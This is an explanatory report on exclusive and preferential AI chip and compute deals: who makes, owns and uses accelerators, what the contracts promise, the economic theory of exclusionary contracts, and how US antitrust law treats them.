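# Exclusive AI chip and compute deals and who can build frontier AI

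## Who makes, owns and uses AI chips

Developers train the most capable AI models on very large numbers of specialised chips. A handful of companies design these chips, a single Taiwanese company fabricates nearly all of them, and a few very large technology companies own most of the finished chips. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, own almost none. They get their computing capacity through contracts, and in some of these, one side promises to serve the other first or not to deal with the other's rivals.

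Exclusive and preferential deals for AI chips matter because a company without chips cannot be a frontier lab, meaning a developer that can train models at or near the highest current capability. In principle, a company could stop a competitor from being one by buying or reserving the chips that competitor needs. How far this is possible in practice depends on where the chips come from, who holds them, and the terms of the contracts.

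### What a lab needs chips for

An accelerator is a chip built for AI calculations, which involve enormous numbers of simple operations done in parallel. Nvidia's accelerators are GPUs, which descend from graphics chips and still handle a fairly wide range of calculations. Google's TPUs are more specialised, with designs customised for the specific operations that AI models use, according to Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made*. One accelerator draws about 1,000 watts, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. Nvidia's H100 cost about $34,000 at its release in 2022, and a frontier project needs tens to hundreds of thousands of such chips. "Compute" here means the capacity to run AI calculations, whether a company owns the chips or rents them.

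AI labs spend most of their research and development compute budgets on work other than the final training runs for released models. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, with 9.6% going to those final runs. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. For two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026, the final runs' shares were 22.6% and 12.3% respectively. Three companies is a small sample, and the figures measure spending rather than computation. Experiments keep chips less busy than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a somewhat higher share of the computation.

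Labs also need compute for inference, which means running a finished model for users. OpenAI divided its 2025 compute roughly evenly between inference and R&D. Anthropic uses a larger share for R&D. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company's compute cost $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, and that less than a third of that went to serving customers.

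A lab that can rent enough chips for one big training run may still be unable to compete, because it also needs chips for the many attempts that fail and for serving the paying customers who fund the next model. However, a lab behind the frontier can learn from others what works and skip much of the experimentation, so it might catch up with less compute than the leaders used. The evidence for this is weak, since MiniMax's higher share is consistent with it but Z.ai's share is not.

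### From design to data centre

The supply chain starts with chip designers. Epoch AI estimates that the designers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei had together shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, with Nvidia accounting for about half the units and over 66% of the computing capacity. Designing a new chip takes a year or more, and most designers then have another company manufacture it.

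Companies that design AI chips nearly always have them made by the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). TSMC is a foundry, meaning it makes chips to other companies' designs, and its customers include Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. The exception is Huawei, which uses a separate manufacturing chain because US export controls restrict its access to TSMC. TSMC itself depends on a single supplier for the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest features on the silicon. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes them.

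A processor also needs memory that can supply data fast enough. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the most expensive component of an accelerator, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of it. Epoch AI judges that HBM was perhaps the tightest constraint on chip production in late 2025. The last manufacturing step is packaging, in which TSMC uses a technique called CoWoS to mount the processor and memory stacks side by side in one unit. Output can grow only as fast as the slowest of these steps, so some buyers reserve memory and packaging before the chips are made.

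Server makers then build the accelerators into racks, and a data-centre owner installs them, which takes weeks to months. The owner is usually a hyperscaler, one of the largest cloud and data-centre companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and, in some counts, Oracle), or a neocloud, a smaller company such as CoreWeave that mainly rents out accelerators. Finally, a lab signs a contract with the owner and starts running jobs. A deal at any of these steps can be exclusive, and a lab may be affected by a contract signed three steps earlier between companies it has never dealt with.

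### Owning compute and using it

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts at the equivalent of around 5 million Nvidia H100s, with Google's own TPUs accounting for almost 4 million of that. Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the total, not counting smuggled chips or capacity they rent abroad.

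Nobody publishes who bought which chips, so these figures are estimates. For Nvidia, Epoch AI starts with the company's statements that its top four or five customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. It divides that half among the hyperscalers using analysts' estimates, then checks the result against each company's capital spending. Ownership of Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips is easier to estimate because both companies kept the chips they designed through 2025.

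Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts chips that a lab rents as belonging to the cloud provider. This is the right way to count ownership, but it makes ownership a poor guide to who can train what. OpenAI is not among the large owners, yet it probably used more compute at the end of 2025 than any other lab. Google owns a quarter of the world stock, but its AI lab, Google DeepMind, can use only part of it because Google rents much of it to outside customers and needs more for search and advertising. An owner can, however, choose its customers once existing commitments run out, and can promise a lab exclusivity.

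The best public figures on AI chip use come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). They cover research, training and inference in December 2025, measured in H100-equivalents (H100e). A fleet's size in H100e is its total peak 8-bit operations per second divided by the peak for one H100. For example, a million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as 2.3 million H100e.

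| Lab | Median estimate, December 2025 (million H100e) | 90% interval (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

SpaceXAI is the former xAI, now part of SpaceX. The intervals cover the middle 90% of results from simulations that sample each uncertain input many times. OpenAI's and DeepMind's intervals overlap so much that their order in the table means little.

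The reliability of each row depends on what the lab or its parent has disclosed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) sets out the inputs. OpenAI published its fleet's electrical power, which was 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this into chips by assuming that OpenAI's purchases followed Nvidia's sales mix, with a lag for installation. The main uncertainty is whether the 1.9 gigawatts covers only the computing equipment or whole buildings, including cooling. Epoch AI gives the second reading a 10% chance. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gives 1.64 million, which is close enough to the power-based estimate to support it.

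Anthropic's row is based on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. A competitor's estimate deserves some suspicion, and Anthropic's spending suggests a lower figure. The memo implies that Anthropic had roughly three-quarters as much power as OpenAI, but Anthropic reportedly spent only about 42% as much on cloud compute in 2025. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic's capacity may have arrived late in the year, or that its chips, many of them Amazon's Trainium2, cost less. Project Rainier, a campus in Indiana that Amazon reportedly built for Anthropic, also supports a large total, since it alone held about 470,000 H100e.

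SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because SpaceX has stated how many chips sit in its two Colossus data centres in Memphis. (A model run in the documentation gives 635,000 rather than 615,000, a difference that changes nothing here.)

The compute estimates for DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are the least certain because it is unclear how much of its parent company's compute each lab uses. Epoch AI estimates that Google owns about 5 million H100e, of which 69% was running. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute serves its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses DeepMind's share of each half, with medians of 35% for the cloud half (business customers running Google's Gemini models) and 57% for the internal half. That gives DeepMind 46% of the running fleet, though anything from a third to two-thirds is plausible. It is also unclear what should count as DeepMind's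 compute, since some of its research may serve Google's ordinary products. Meta does not disclose how much compute its recommendation systems for posts and advertisements use, but it is a great deal, and Epoch AI calls its assumption that the lab gets about half of Meta's compute "vibe-sy".

Every row uses H100e, which measures theoretical peak arithmetic, but inference often depends more on memory and on the links between chips. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li finds that the capacity to serve AI agents grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Two labs with equal H100e could therefore serve quite different numbers of users.

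Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100e were operating at the end of 2025 and that the five labs probably had less than half. Recommendation systems, smaller developers and models for images, audio and biology used much of the rest. That leaves room for a newcomer, but some of this compute, such as what Meta uses to rank posts, is not for rent.

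These figures are now a year old, and the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year (You, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*). Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, a running list of its work, shows no revision of the lab-by-lab estimates between 9 September and late November 2026. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and related infrastructure between July and September 2026, and its compute spending is growing fourfold a year (You, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). OpenAI's spending is growing about threefold a year, so the gap between the two has probably narrowed. SpaceXAI's position has also changed, because SpaceX has expanded its data centres but now rents part of them to Anthropic and Google. I would rely on the December 2025 ranking only to show that there were five very large users, none of them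 dominant.

### What the contracts promise

Compute deals combine six kinds of promise.

| Contract type | The promise | Who is bound | Who might be shut out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive purchasing | A buyer will get an input from one supplier only | The buyer, often a lab | Rival clouds or chip sellers |
| Exclusive supply | A supplier will not sell an input to the buyer's rivals | The supplier | Rival labs |
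| Right of first refusal | A supplier may take a piece of business before the buyer gives it to anyone else | The buyer | Rival suppliers, for whatever business the holder takes |
| Capacity reservation | A supplier commits future output to one buyer, often for prepayment or a duty to pay regardless of use | Both sides | Later buyers, if little output remains |
| Limits on whom a cloud may serve | A cloud will not rent certain chips or sites to certain customers | The cloud | Those customers |
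| Exclusive distribution of a model | A lab will offer its model through one cloud only | The lab | Rival clouds |

Exclusive supply threatens competing labs most directly because it removes an input they need. Economists call this input foreclosure. Exclusive purchasing takes a customer away from rival suppliers (customer foreclosure), and it affects other labs only if those suppliers shrink or close as a result. It can also hurt the lab that signed the deal if the chosen supplier cannot build fast enough. Exclusive distribution covers the finished model rather than the chips, but it also directs demand for compute to the chosen cloud, because customers who reach a model through that cloud run it on the cloud's hardware.

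Few publicly known deals are strictly exclusive. The main example of an exclusive deal is the contract that Microsoft and OpenAI began in 2019, but OpenAI has since added Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon as suppliers. Amazon and Google now each sell compute to both OpenAI and Anthropic, which a general promise to supply only one lab would forbid.

Most deals give a buyer priority or volume rather than exclusivity. Anthropic's are the best documented, because the company has filed to go public. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026), a contract tally by a small market newsletter, uses the 10 November 2026 filing to describe minimum-spend agreements with Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Anthropic must pay whether or not it uses the capacity, but it can leave if a supplier commits a material breach and fails to fix it. These payment terms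 do not stop Google from serving other customers, but chips are scarce, and a cloud provider that has committed its next two years of output to one lab has little to offer another.

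## When an exclusive contract can shut out a rival: the economics

An exclusive contract limits one of its parties, and that party will usually want something in return. Economists have argued since the 1950s about whether a seller who only wants to keep a competitor out can afford to pay for exclusivity. Most of their models concern exclusive purchasing, where the buyer promises not to buy from the seller's competitors. In the AI industry, the buyer would be a lab or a cloud company, the seller would be an established chip designer or cloud company, and the company at risk would be an entrant, meaning a supplier that might start to compete. Cutting a rival lab off from chips is a different problem, and economists have mostly analysed it separately.

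### The Chicago objection

Aaron Director and Edward Levi argued in 1956 that a firm would lose money by paying buyers to shut out a competitor. Richard Posner and Robert Bork developed the argument in the 1970s, and it became a central claim of the Chicago School of antitrust. Posner criticized a ruling against the United Shoe Machinery Corporation, whose leases made customers pay damages if they switched to another supplier. He doubted that customers would help strengthen a monopoly "without insisting on being compensated" for losing cheaper suppliers (quoted in Landeo and Spier 2012, *It Takes Three to Tango*).

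*Exclusive Dealing* (Ramseyer, Rasmusen and Wiley, 2013) illustrates the argument with a numerical example. A retailer can buy a product from several competing producers at its production cost of $10 a unit. It buys 30 units, which are worth $450 more to it than it pays. If one producer gets a monopoly, the price rises to $25, and the retailer buys 15 units and gains only $112.50. Signing an exclusive contract that creates the monopoly therefore costs the retailer $337.50. The monopolist earns $15 on each of the 15 units, or $225, so it cannot afford to compensate the retailer.

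The missing $112.50 comes from the 15 units that the retailer no longer buys. They were worth more than they cost to make, and the retailer loses that difference without anyone else gaining it. Bork concluded that firms must be signing exclusive contracts for other, efficient reasons, and that courts should allow them.

The arithmetic is right, but it depends on strong assumptions. One buyer's refusal must be enough to preserve competition, competition must bring the price down to cost, and the buyer's interests must match the final consumer's.

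In 2005, Joseph Farrell questioned the assumption that competition drives price down to cost. *Exclusive Contracts with Cournot Competition* (2020) describes his example, in which firms compete by choosing how much to produce and the price stays somewhat above cost. For some combinations of production costs, the buyer and the established seller together lose when a more efficient rival enters, so they have a joint reason to keep it out. Farrell's example may fit the chip market better than a model in which price falls to cost, because chip designers have to book factory capacity long before they sell.

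### A penalty that the entrant pays

In 1987 Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton answered the objection by showing that the seller and buyer can take money from the entrant, so the seller does not have to compensate the buyer out of its own profit. The contract lets the buyer leave if it pays a penalty. To win the buyer, an entrant must cut its price by enough to cover the penalty, which works like an entry fee.

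The lecture notes *Entry Deterrence and Predation* give a simple example. A buyer wants one unit and values it at 1. The established seller can make it for 1/2. The entrant's cost is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, and nobody knows it when the buyer decides whether to sign the contract.

- **Without a contract**, the entrant makes the sale at a price of 1/2 whenever its cost is below 1/2. Otherwise the established seller charges 1. The buyer gains 1/2 half of the time, or 1/4 on average.
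- **With a contract**, the price is 3/4 and the penalty for buying elsewhere is 1/2. The buyer still gains 1/4, so it has no reason to refuse. The entrant can now win only by charging 1/4 or less, and its chance of entering falls from 1/2 to 1/4.

An entrant with a cost of 0.4 now stays out, even though it could make the product more cheaply than the established seller. The seller's expected profit rises from 1/4 to 5/16, while the entrant's falls from 1/8 to 1/32.

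The scheme fails if the seller and buyer can rewrite their contract. Suppose the entrant with a cost of 0.4 offers to sell at 0.45. The seller and buyer would both gain by dropping the penalty, letting the entrant make the product and sharing the saving. Spier and Whinston (1995), in *On the Efficiency of Privately Stipulated Damages for Breach of Contract*, showed that Aghion and Bolton's result no longer holds when renegotiation alone is added to the model, but holds again if the model also includes investment. In an experiment with students at Yale, Landeo and Spier found that the chance to renegotiate led to lower penalties and higher prices for entrants.

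Courts also generally do not enforce penalties that exceed the seller's actual loss. Ramseyer and colleagues therefore think the scheme is mostly of theoretical interest. Landeo and Spier are less dismissive and note that courts often enforce such clauses in practice.

Compute contracts can have a similar effect without any clause that looks like a penalty. A lab that must pay for reserved capacity whether or not it uses it saves nothing by moving that work to a new supplier. Unless the lab can resell the capacity, the new supplier cannot win the work at any positive price. But this applies only to the capacity under contract. At Anthropic's recent rate of growth, a commitment equal to this year's spending would cover only a quarter of next year's.

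### Buyers who cannot act together

When there are several buyers, one buyer alone may be unable to bring in an entrant. *Naked Exclusion* (Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley, 1991) models this situation, assuming that an entrant must reach a minimum size to produce at a competitive cost. In the paper's example, the entrant needs 15 of 100 customers, so a seller can keep it out by signing 86 of them to exclusive contracts.

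Each customer's decision then depends on what it expects the others to do. If it expects them to sign, it gains nothing by refusing, because there will be nobody else to buy from. It will therefore sign for almost nothing in return. If it expects them to refuse, it should refuse too. All the customers would be better off refusing together, but they can all end up signing.

Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston corrected and extended this analysis in 2000. A seller need not rely on pessimistic customers if it can make different offers to different buyers or approach them one at a time. Suppose, for example, that each buyer loses 8 if it has to pay the monopoly price, and the seller gains 6 from each buyer that pays it.

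| Buyers in the market | Free buyers the entrant needs | Buyers the seller must sign | Cost at 8 each | Monopoly profit protected | Does exclusion pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 6 | No |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 16 | 18 | Yes |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 24 | 18 | No |

The top row shows the Chicago objection. In the middle row, the seller pays two buyers 8 each to sign, which fully compensates them. The third buyer hasn't signed and could still buy from the entrant, but the entrant needs two buyers, so it stays out. The third buyer then pays the monopoly price and gets no compensation. The seller spends 16 to protect a profit of 18, so it gains 2 at the third buyer's expense.

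If the three buyers decide in turn and can see each other's decisions, the seller can get the same result almost for free. The first buyer knows that if it refuses, the seller can still profitably pay the other two to sign. Since it would face the monopoly price either way, it signs for a token amount. The seller then needs only one more signature. If the second buyer refuses, the seller will pay the third buyer 8, because keeping the entrant out brings in 12 in profit from the second and third buyers. Knowing this, the second buyer also signs for a token amount.

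Secrecy makes the outcome harder to predict, and most large compute contracts are at least partly confidential. *Exclusive Contracts with Cournot Competition* cites work by Jeanine Miklós-Thal and Greg Shaffer suggesting that, when buyers cannot see one another's offers, dividing them may work only if they hold the right beliefs.

Some laboratory evidence supports the theory. In Landeo and Spier (2009), *Naked Exclusion*, letting buyers talk to each other before deciding reduced exclusion when the seller had to make everyone the same offer. When buyers could talk, exclusion was more likely if the seller could make them different offers. Evidence from real markets is thinner. Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (2000), replying to Segal and Whinston in a paper also titled *Naked Exclusion*, acknowledged that the leading US Supreme Court cases did not fit their assumptions and that the theory still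 needed testing elsewhere.

Fumagalli and Motta found in *Buyers' miscoordination, entry, and downstream competition* that exclusion becomes less likely as the number of buyers falls, and that a single purchasing agency would prevent the coordination failure altogether. A few hyperscalers own most of the world's AI compute, and Google and Amazon each need enough accelerators to justify designing their own. If one such customer is enough to support a new chip designer, the bottom row of the table applies and exclusion is too expensive. A new cloud company that needs hundreds of small customers is in a weaker position, closer to the middle row.

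Many of the companies at risk are already in the market, so their concern is how fast they can grow. White, in *Naked Exclusion by a Dominant Supplier*, discusses a model by Patrick DeGraba in which exclusive contracts limit an existing rival's expansion. The model does not depend on entry costs or on buyers failing to coordinate. White considers this the more relevant case in practice.

### Buyers that compete with each other

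Labs and cloud companies use chips to make competing services. Economists disagree about whether this competition makes exclusion easier or harder.

Fumagalli and Motta argued in *Exclusive Dealing and Entry, when Buyers Compete* (2006) that fierce competition among buyers protects the entrant. A buyer that doesn't sign an exclusive contract can get cheaper supplies, undercut the buyers that signed and take their customers. Its orders might then grow enough to support the entrant on their own. Since every buyer would like to be in that position, none of them signs.

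Abito and Wright (2006), in *Exclusive dealing with imperfect downstream competition*, reached the opposite conclusion. They consider two retailers selling almost identical products:

- If neither signs, both get cheap supplies, but they compete away nearly all their profit.
- If one signs, the established seller cuts the price it charges that retailer down to its own cost. The free retailer has to price just below that to win customers, so it still earns almost nothing.
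- If both sign, the seller earns a monopoly profit and can share some of it with them.

A retailer in this model gives up almost nothing by signing, so a small payment is enough to persuade it. Final consumers, who have no say in the contract, bear the loss. The Chicago objection doesn't account for this possibility because it rests on the assumption that buyers and consumers have the same interests.

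Fumagalli and Motta disagree with Abito and Wright about what happens to buyers that have signed if another buyer refuses. Fumagalli and Motta assume that staying in business has a small fixed cost. The buyers that signed have expensive supplies, so they cannot cover this cost and have to leave the market. The free buyer then becomes a monopolist, which makes refusing very profitable. Abito and Wright think the seller would pay the small fixed cost to keep its customers in business. But they also find that buyers refuse to sign if their products are different enough and the seller can charge only a price per unit.

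Wright (2009), in *Exclusive Dealing and Entry, When Buyers Compete*, also reported errors in Fumagalli and Motta's analysis of contracts that combine a fixed fee with a price per unit. With those errors corrected, the entrant is excluded if it needs large scale or has only a modest cost advantage.

Abito and Wright's assumption about survival seems more realistic for frontier labs. A lab that pays somewhat more for compute than its competitors does not close immediately, and its supplier has a good reason to help it. But their model also assumes the established seller can make as much as it wants. A chip supplier that has sold all of next year's output can cut its price, but it cannot give a loyal lab more chips. A lab that finds extra chips elsewhere would then have an advantage that the established supplier could not match, as in Fumagalli and Motta's model. A shortage therefore makes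 it harder to stop labs from buying from new chip suppliers.

### Keeping an input from a rival

A company can also weaken its competitors by making their inputs more expensive. Steven Salop and David Scheffman called this "raising rivals' costs" in 1983. Ramseyer and colleagues illustrate it with a firm that uses 1.8 units of boron and 0.2 of zinc to make its product, while its rivals use one unit of each. Both materials start at $1 a unit, so everyone's cost is $2. If a tax raises the price of zinc to $2, the firm's cost rises to $2.20 and its rivals' to $3. The firm can then charge $2.99 and take all the customers.

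Thomas Krattenmaker and Salop applied the idea to contracts in 1986. A company might pay suppliers not to deal with its rivals, or contract for so much of the supply that rivals have to pay more for the rest. One difficulty, according to Rasmusen and colleagues, is that the suppliers have to give up profit to benefit the excluding company. Ramseyer and colleagues add that a company trying to buy up an input has to pay for units it does not want. If the higher price leads its rivals to buy 50 fewer units, the company must buy those 50 as well and destroy them, since reselling them would bring the price back down.

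This second objection is weaker for accelerators, because a lab that reserves more of them than it needs to serve customers can use the rest for research. Over-buying costs the lab only the difference between the price of the extra chips and their value for research, and that difference may be small.

In 1990, Janusz Ordover, Garth Saloner and Salop studied vertical integration, in which a supplier and one of its customers become a single firm. According to Besanson's summary in *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), the combined firm can profit from foreclosing competitors even if the input it supplies is not strictly essential. The competitors can go to other suppliers, but those suppliers face less competition and can charge more. A lab that lost access to Nvidia's chips, for example, might have to pay more for Google's TPUs and spend time adapting its software.

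Higher costs can have lasting effects in this industry. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, argued that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly because they are very expensive to train and cheap to run. The second half of that argument is weaker now because running the models takes much more compute than it did in 2023. But training is still expensive, and a lab that pays more for compute than its competitors will find it harder to recover.

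### When would a chip supplier refuse to sell?

The following derivation is the report's own, and its numbers are only illustrative. A supplier owns part of one lab and is considering whether to refuse a competing lab's order for *q* chips. It would earn a margin of *m* on each chip, meaning the price minus the cost of making it. If it refuses, it can sell a fraction *r* of the chips to other customers at the same price. Refusing therefore costs it

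*q* × *m* × (1 − *r*).

The competing lab then has less compute and loses some of its business, and the favoured lab's profit rises by *G*. The supplier owns a fraction *s* of the favoured lab, so its share of the gain is *s* × *G*. Refusing is profitable if

*s* × *G* > *q* × *m* × (1 − *r*).

Suppose the order is for 100,000 chips, the margin is $20,000 per chip, and refusing it would raise the favoured lab's profit by $3 billion. The table shows the supplier's net gain or loss.

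| Market conditions | Cost of refusing | Supplier owns 100% of the favoured lab | Supplier owns 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips are plentiful and none of the refused chips sell elsewhere | $2 billion | +$1 billion | −$1.85 billion |
| Chips are scarce and 95% of them sell elsewhere | $0.1 billion | +$2.9 billion | +$0.05 billion |

In a shortage, a supplier that refuses to sell chips to one customer can sell them to the next in the queue, so it loses very little by refusing. This lowers the ownership stake needed to make refusal worthwhile from 67% to just over 3%.

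However, a supplier with a 5% stake keeps only 5% of the profit it shifts to the favoured lab, or $150 million out of $3 billion. After the cost of refusing the other lab, its gain is only $50 million. Small risks could easily outweigh this. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the rejected lab takes an equally large order elsewhere in a later year, when chips are plentiful, the expected loss is $200 million, four times the supplier's gain.

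The assumed gain of $3 billion may also be too high. The supplier might sell the chips it withheld from the rejected lab to a cloud company that then rents them to that lab. The favoured lab needs spare compute to serve any customers it wins, and with several frontier labs in the market, some of the rejected lab's customers will go to other labs.

A contract can give the supplier a much stronger motive to shut out a rival lab than a small stake does. The favoured lab could offer the supplier up to the full $3 billion to turn its competitor away. In a shortage, that leaves $2.9 billion for the two of them to share, even if the supplier owns none of the lab. The rejected lab can make an offer too, but if there are only two labs, the favoured one can usually pay more, because a monopoly is worth more than the chance to compete. With five labs, shutting out one competitor also benefits the other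 three, which pay nothing for it. Payments or special terms in exchange for not supplying a competitor are therefore more worrying than a small shareholding.

### A similar condition for access to models

Besanson models a related choice. A company sells access to its AI model through an API, the interface that lets other companies' software use the model, and also has an application of its own. It can give competing applications slower or otherwise worse service. The model concerns this kind of access, not access to chips. In it, the company gives its rivals worse service than its own application if

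α × m_U × s_U × [(1 − s_U) + s] > (p × ρ × η) / q_i.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| α | Share of an application's quality that depends on the service it gets from the AI model |
| m_U | The company's profit margin on its own application |
| s_U | Market share of the company's own application |
| s | Market share of each competing application |
| p | Price of access to the API |
| ρ | Probability that a competing application enters the market |
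| η | Percentage change in that probability when service quality rises by 1% |
| q_i | Quality of service that the company gives competing application *i* |

The left side is what the company gains when users move to its own application. The right side is the API revenue it loses when poor service drives competing developers away. A larger margin on its own application makes discrimination more attractive, while a higher API price makes it less so. A chip supplier faces a similar trade-off, but it has less control after delivery if it sells the chips outright. An API provider can change the quality of its service at any time, and outsiders may find the change hard to detect.

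The model has only one API provider, so it leaves out direct competition between providers such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Besanson's numerical estimates are also doubtful. He estimates that the gap between the quality of service Google gives itself and the quality it gives rivals is about 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. But with the listed inputs (α of 0.80, a margin of 0.40, 20 equal rivals and a cost parameter of 1), the paper's formula cannot give a gap above about 0.084. The condition helps clarify the incentives, but the estimates for individual companies deserve little weight.

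### Legitimate reasons for exclusivity

Companies also sign restrictive contracts to help finance large investments. A data centre or chip plant costs billions of dollars before it earns anything, and lenders are more willing to finance it if a customer has already promised to use it. The promise also helps the supplier plan. As Ramseyer and colleagues explain, a buyer may not know exactly how much it will need. An exclusive contract lets the buyer vary its orders while assuring the supplier that they won't go to a competitor.

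A supplier may also need protection for an investment that is worth most to one customer. A cloud company might, for example, spend $10 billion on a data centre that is designed for one lab and would be worth only $6 billion to anyone else. Once the data centre is finished, the lab can threaten to leave unless it gets a lower price, which economists call the hold-up problem. If the cloud company foresees this threat, it will not build without a long-term commitment.

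It is less clear that the commitment has to be exclusive. In a separate paper from 2000, Segal and Whinston studied investment under contracts that the parties can renegotiate. Ramseyer and colleagues summarise the paper as finding that exclusivity affects the incentive to invest only if the investment changes what the buyer could gain from dealing with an outside supplier. Exclusivity might therefore encourage a chip designer to send engineers to help a lab write better software, if the lab could otherwise use what it learned on a competitor's chips. It would do less to encourage investment in a building useful only to the two companies that signed the contract.

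Exclusivity can also protect confidential information. Labs and chip designers may need to share their plans years in advance, and an exclusive partner has fewer opportunities to leak them. Some contracts look exclusive only because the product is scarce. Ramseyer and colleagues compare this to shelf space in a shop, where one producer's goods take up room that another's cannot use. Similarly, an accelerator running one lab's training job is not available to another lab.

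Because of these benefits, even the economists who developed the theory of naked exclusion oppose a general ban. Rasmusen and colleagues wrote in 2000 that any legal test would have to be far more discriminating, and by 2013 they favoured presuming that exclusive contracts are legal. For compute deals, it helps to ask whether a less restrictive promise would have been enough. If a lab guarantees to pay for ten years of a data centre's capacity, the owner can recover its investment even if the lab also rents from other companies. A clause that forbids the lab from renting elsewhere needs some further justification.

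## How courts judge exclusive contracts

A court first decides whether a statute covers the contract, and then how much of the market the contract closes to competitors. It usually waits until late in the case to ask whether a less restrictive promise would have worked. The first two steps are harder for compute than for ordinary goods, because labs rent much of their capacity and some of the promises bind the supplier rather than the customer.

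### The American statutes and a gap in them

Congress wrote section 3 of the Clayton Act (1914) with exclusive contracts in mind. Under the text in the U.S. Code's *Sale, etc., on agreement not to use goods of competitor* (2024), it is unlawful to sell or lease "goods, wares, merchandise, machinery, supplies, or other commodities" on condition that the customer does not use or deal in a competitor's goods. The ban extends to discounts and rebates that carry the same condition. It applies only where the effect "may be to substantially lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly", in the words of the 2020 edition of the U.S. Code. Four kinds of compute deal show how far this reaches:

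- **A chip designer sells accelerators to a neocloud that promises not to install another designer's chips.** Section 3 covers this.
- **A cloud company rents capacity to a lab that promises not to rent elsewhere.** Section 3 probably does not cover this, because courts do not count services as commodities. But the text does include leases of machinery, and in 1922 the Supreme Court applied it to United Shoe's leases. A lab that took whole, identified racks of servers could argue that its contract was a lease too.
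- **A supplier promises a lab not to serve the lab's rivals.** Section 3 does not cover this, since it concerns only conditions on the customer.
- **A designer sells chips for a data centre abroad.** Section 3 does not cover this either, because the goods must be for use, consumption or resale within the United States.

The Sherman Act of 1890 fills most of the gap. Section 1 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, regardless of what they cover or which party they bind. Section 2 forbids a company from monopolising a market or attempting to, even without an agreement, but the company must have monopoly power or a dangerous probability of gaining it. The plaintiffs in *Bryant v. Microsoft*, a suit over Microsoft's exclusive cloud contract with OpenAI, relied on the Sherman Act. Section 1 also applies to agreements between labs, and Felstead warns in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration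 to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) that fear of antitrust suits may deter them from cooperating on safety.

A plaintiff who has to use the Sherman Act cannot rely on the Clayton Act's "may be" wording, which lets a court act on probable harm. The Supreme Court has treated the Clayton Act as the broader of the two statutes.

A company cannot avoid either law by calling an exclusive contract something else. In *Standard Fashion v. Magrane-Houston* (1922), a Boston shop had promised not to sell any other maker's dress patterns. The contract called the shop the maker's agent, but the US Supreme Court treated the shop as a buyer because it took full ownership of the patterns. The maker and its affiliates had about two-fifths of the country's pattern outlets, and the Court ruled the promise unlawful.

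### What makes an exclusive contract unlawful

The leading American cases mostly concern a seller that restricts its customers.

| Case | Who accepted what restriction | Share of the market | Length and exit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Standard Stations* (1949) | 5,937 independent petrol stations in the western US bought only from Standard Oil of California | 6.7% of the region's petrol sales | Mostly year to year, with 30 days' notice | Unlawful |
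| *Tampa Electric* (1961) | A power company agreed to buy all the coal for a new plant from one seller | Under 1% | 20 years | Lawful |
| *Microsoft* (2001) | 14 of the 15 largest North American internet access providers favoured Microsoft's browser | A large majority of internet subscribers | Varied | Unlawful |
| *Dentsply* (2005) | Dealers in artificial teeth could not add rival brands | Dentsply had 75–80% of sales | No fixed term; dealers could leave at any time | Unlawful |
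| *ZF Meritor* (2012) | All four North American makers of heavy trucks had targets of 70–97.5% for buying transmissions from Eaton | About 85% | At least five years | Unlawful |
| *McWane* (2015) | Distributors of US-made pipe fittings risked losing rebates and supplies if they bought from a rival | McWane had over 90% of sales | No fixed term | Unlawful |
| *Qualcomm* (2020) | Apple received payments tied to using Qualcomm's modem chips | No substantial foreclosure, according to the court | Agreements in 2011 and 2013, which Apple ended in 2015 | Lawful |

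The 1949 decision against Standard Oil looks severe today because the company's contracts covered only 6.7% of sales. But its main competitors used similar contracts, so few stations sold more than one brand. The Supreme Court asked only whether the contracts closed a substantial share of the market to rivals, because it doubted that judges could work out how the industry would have developed without the contracts.

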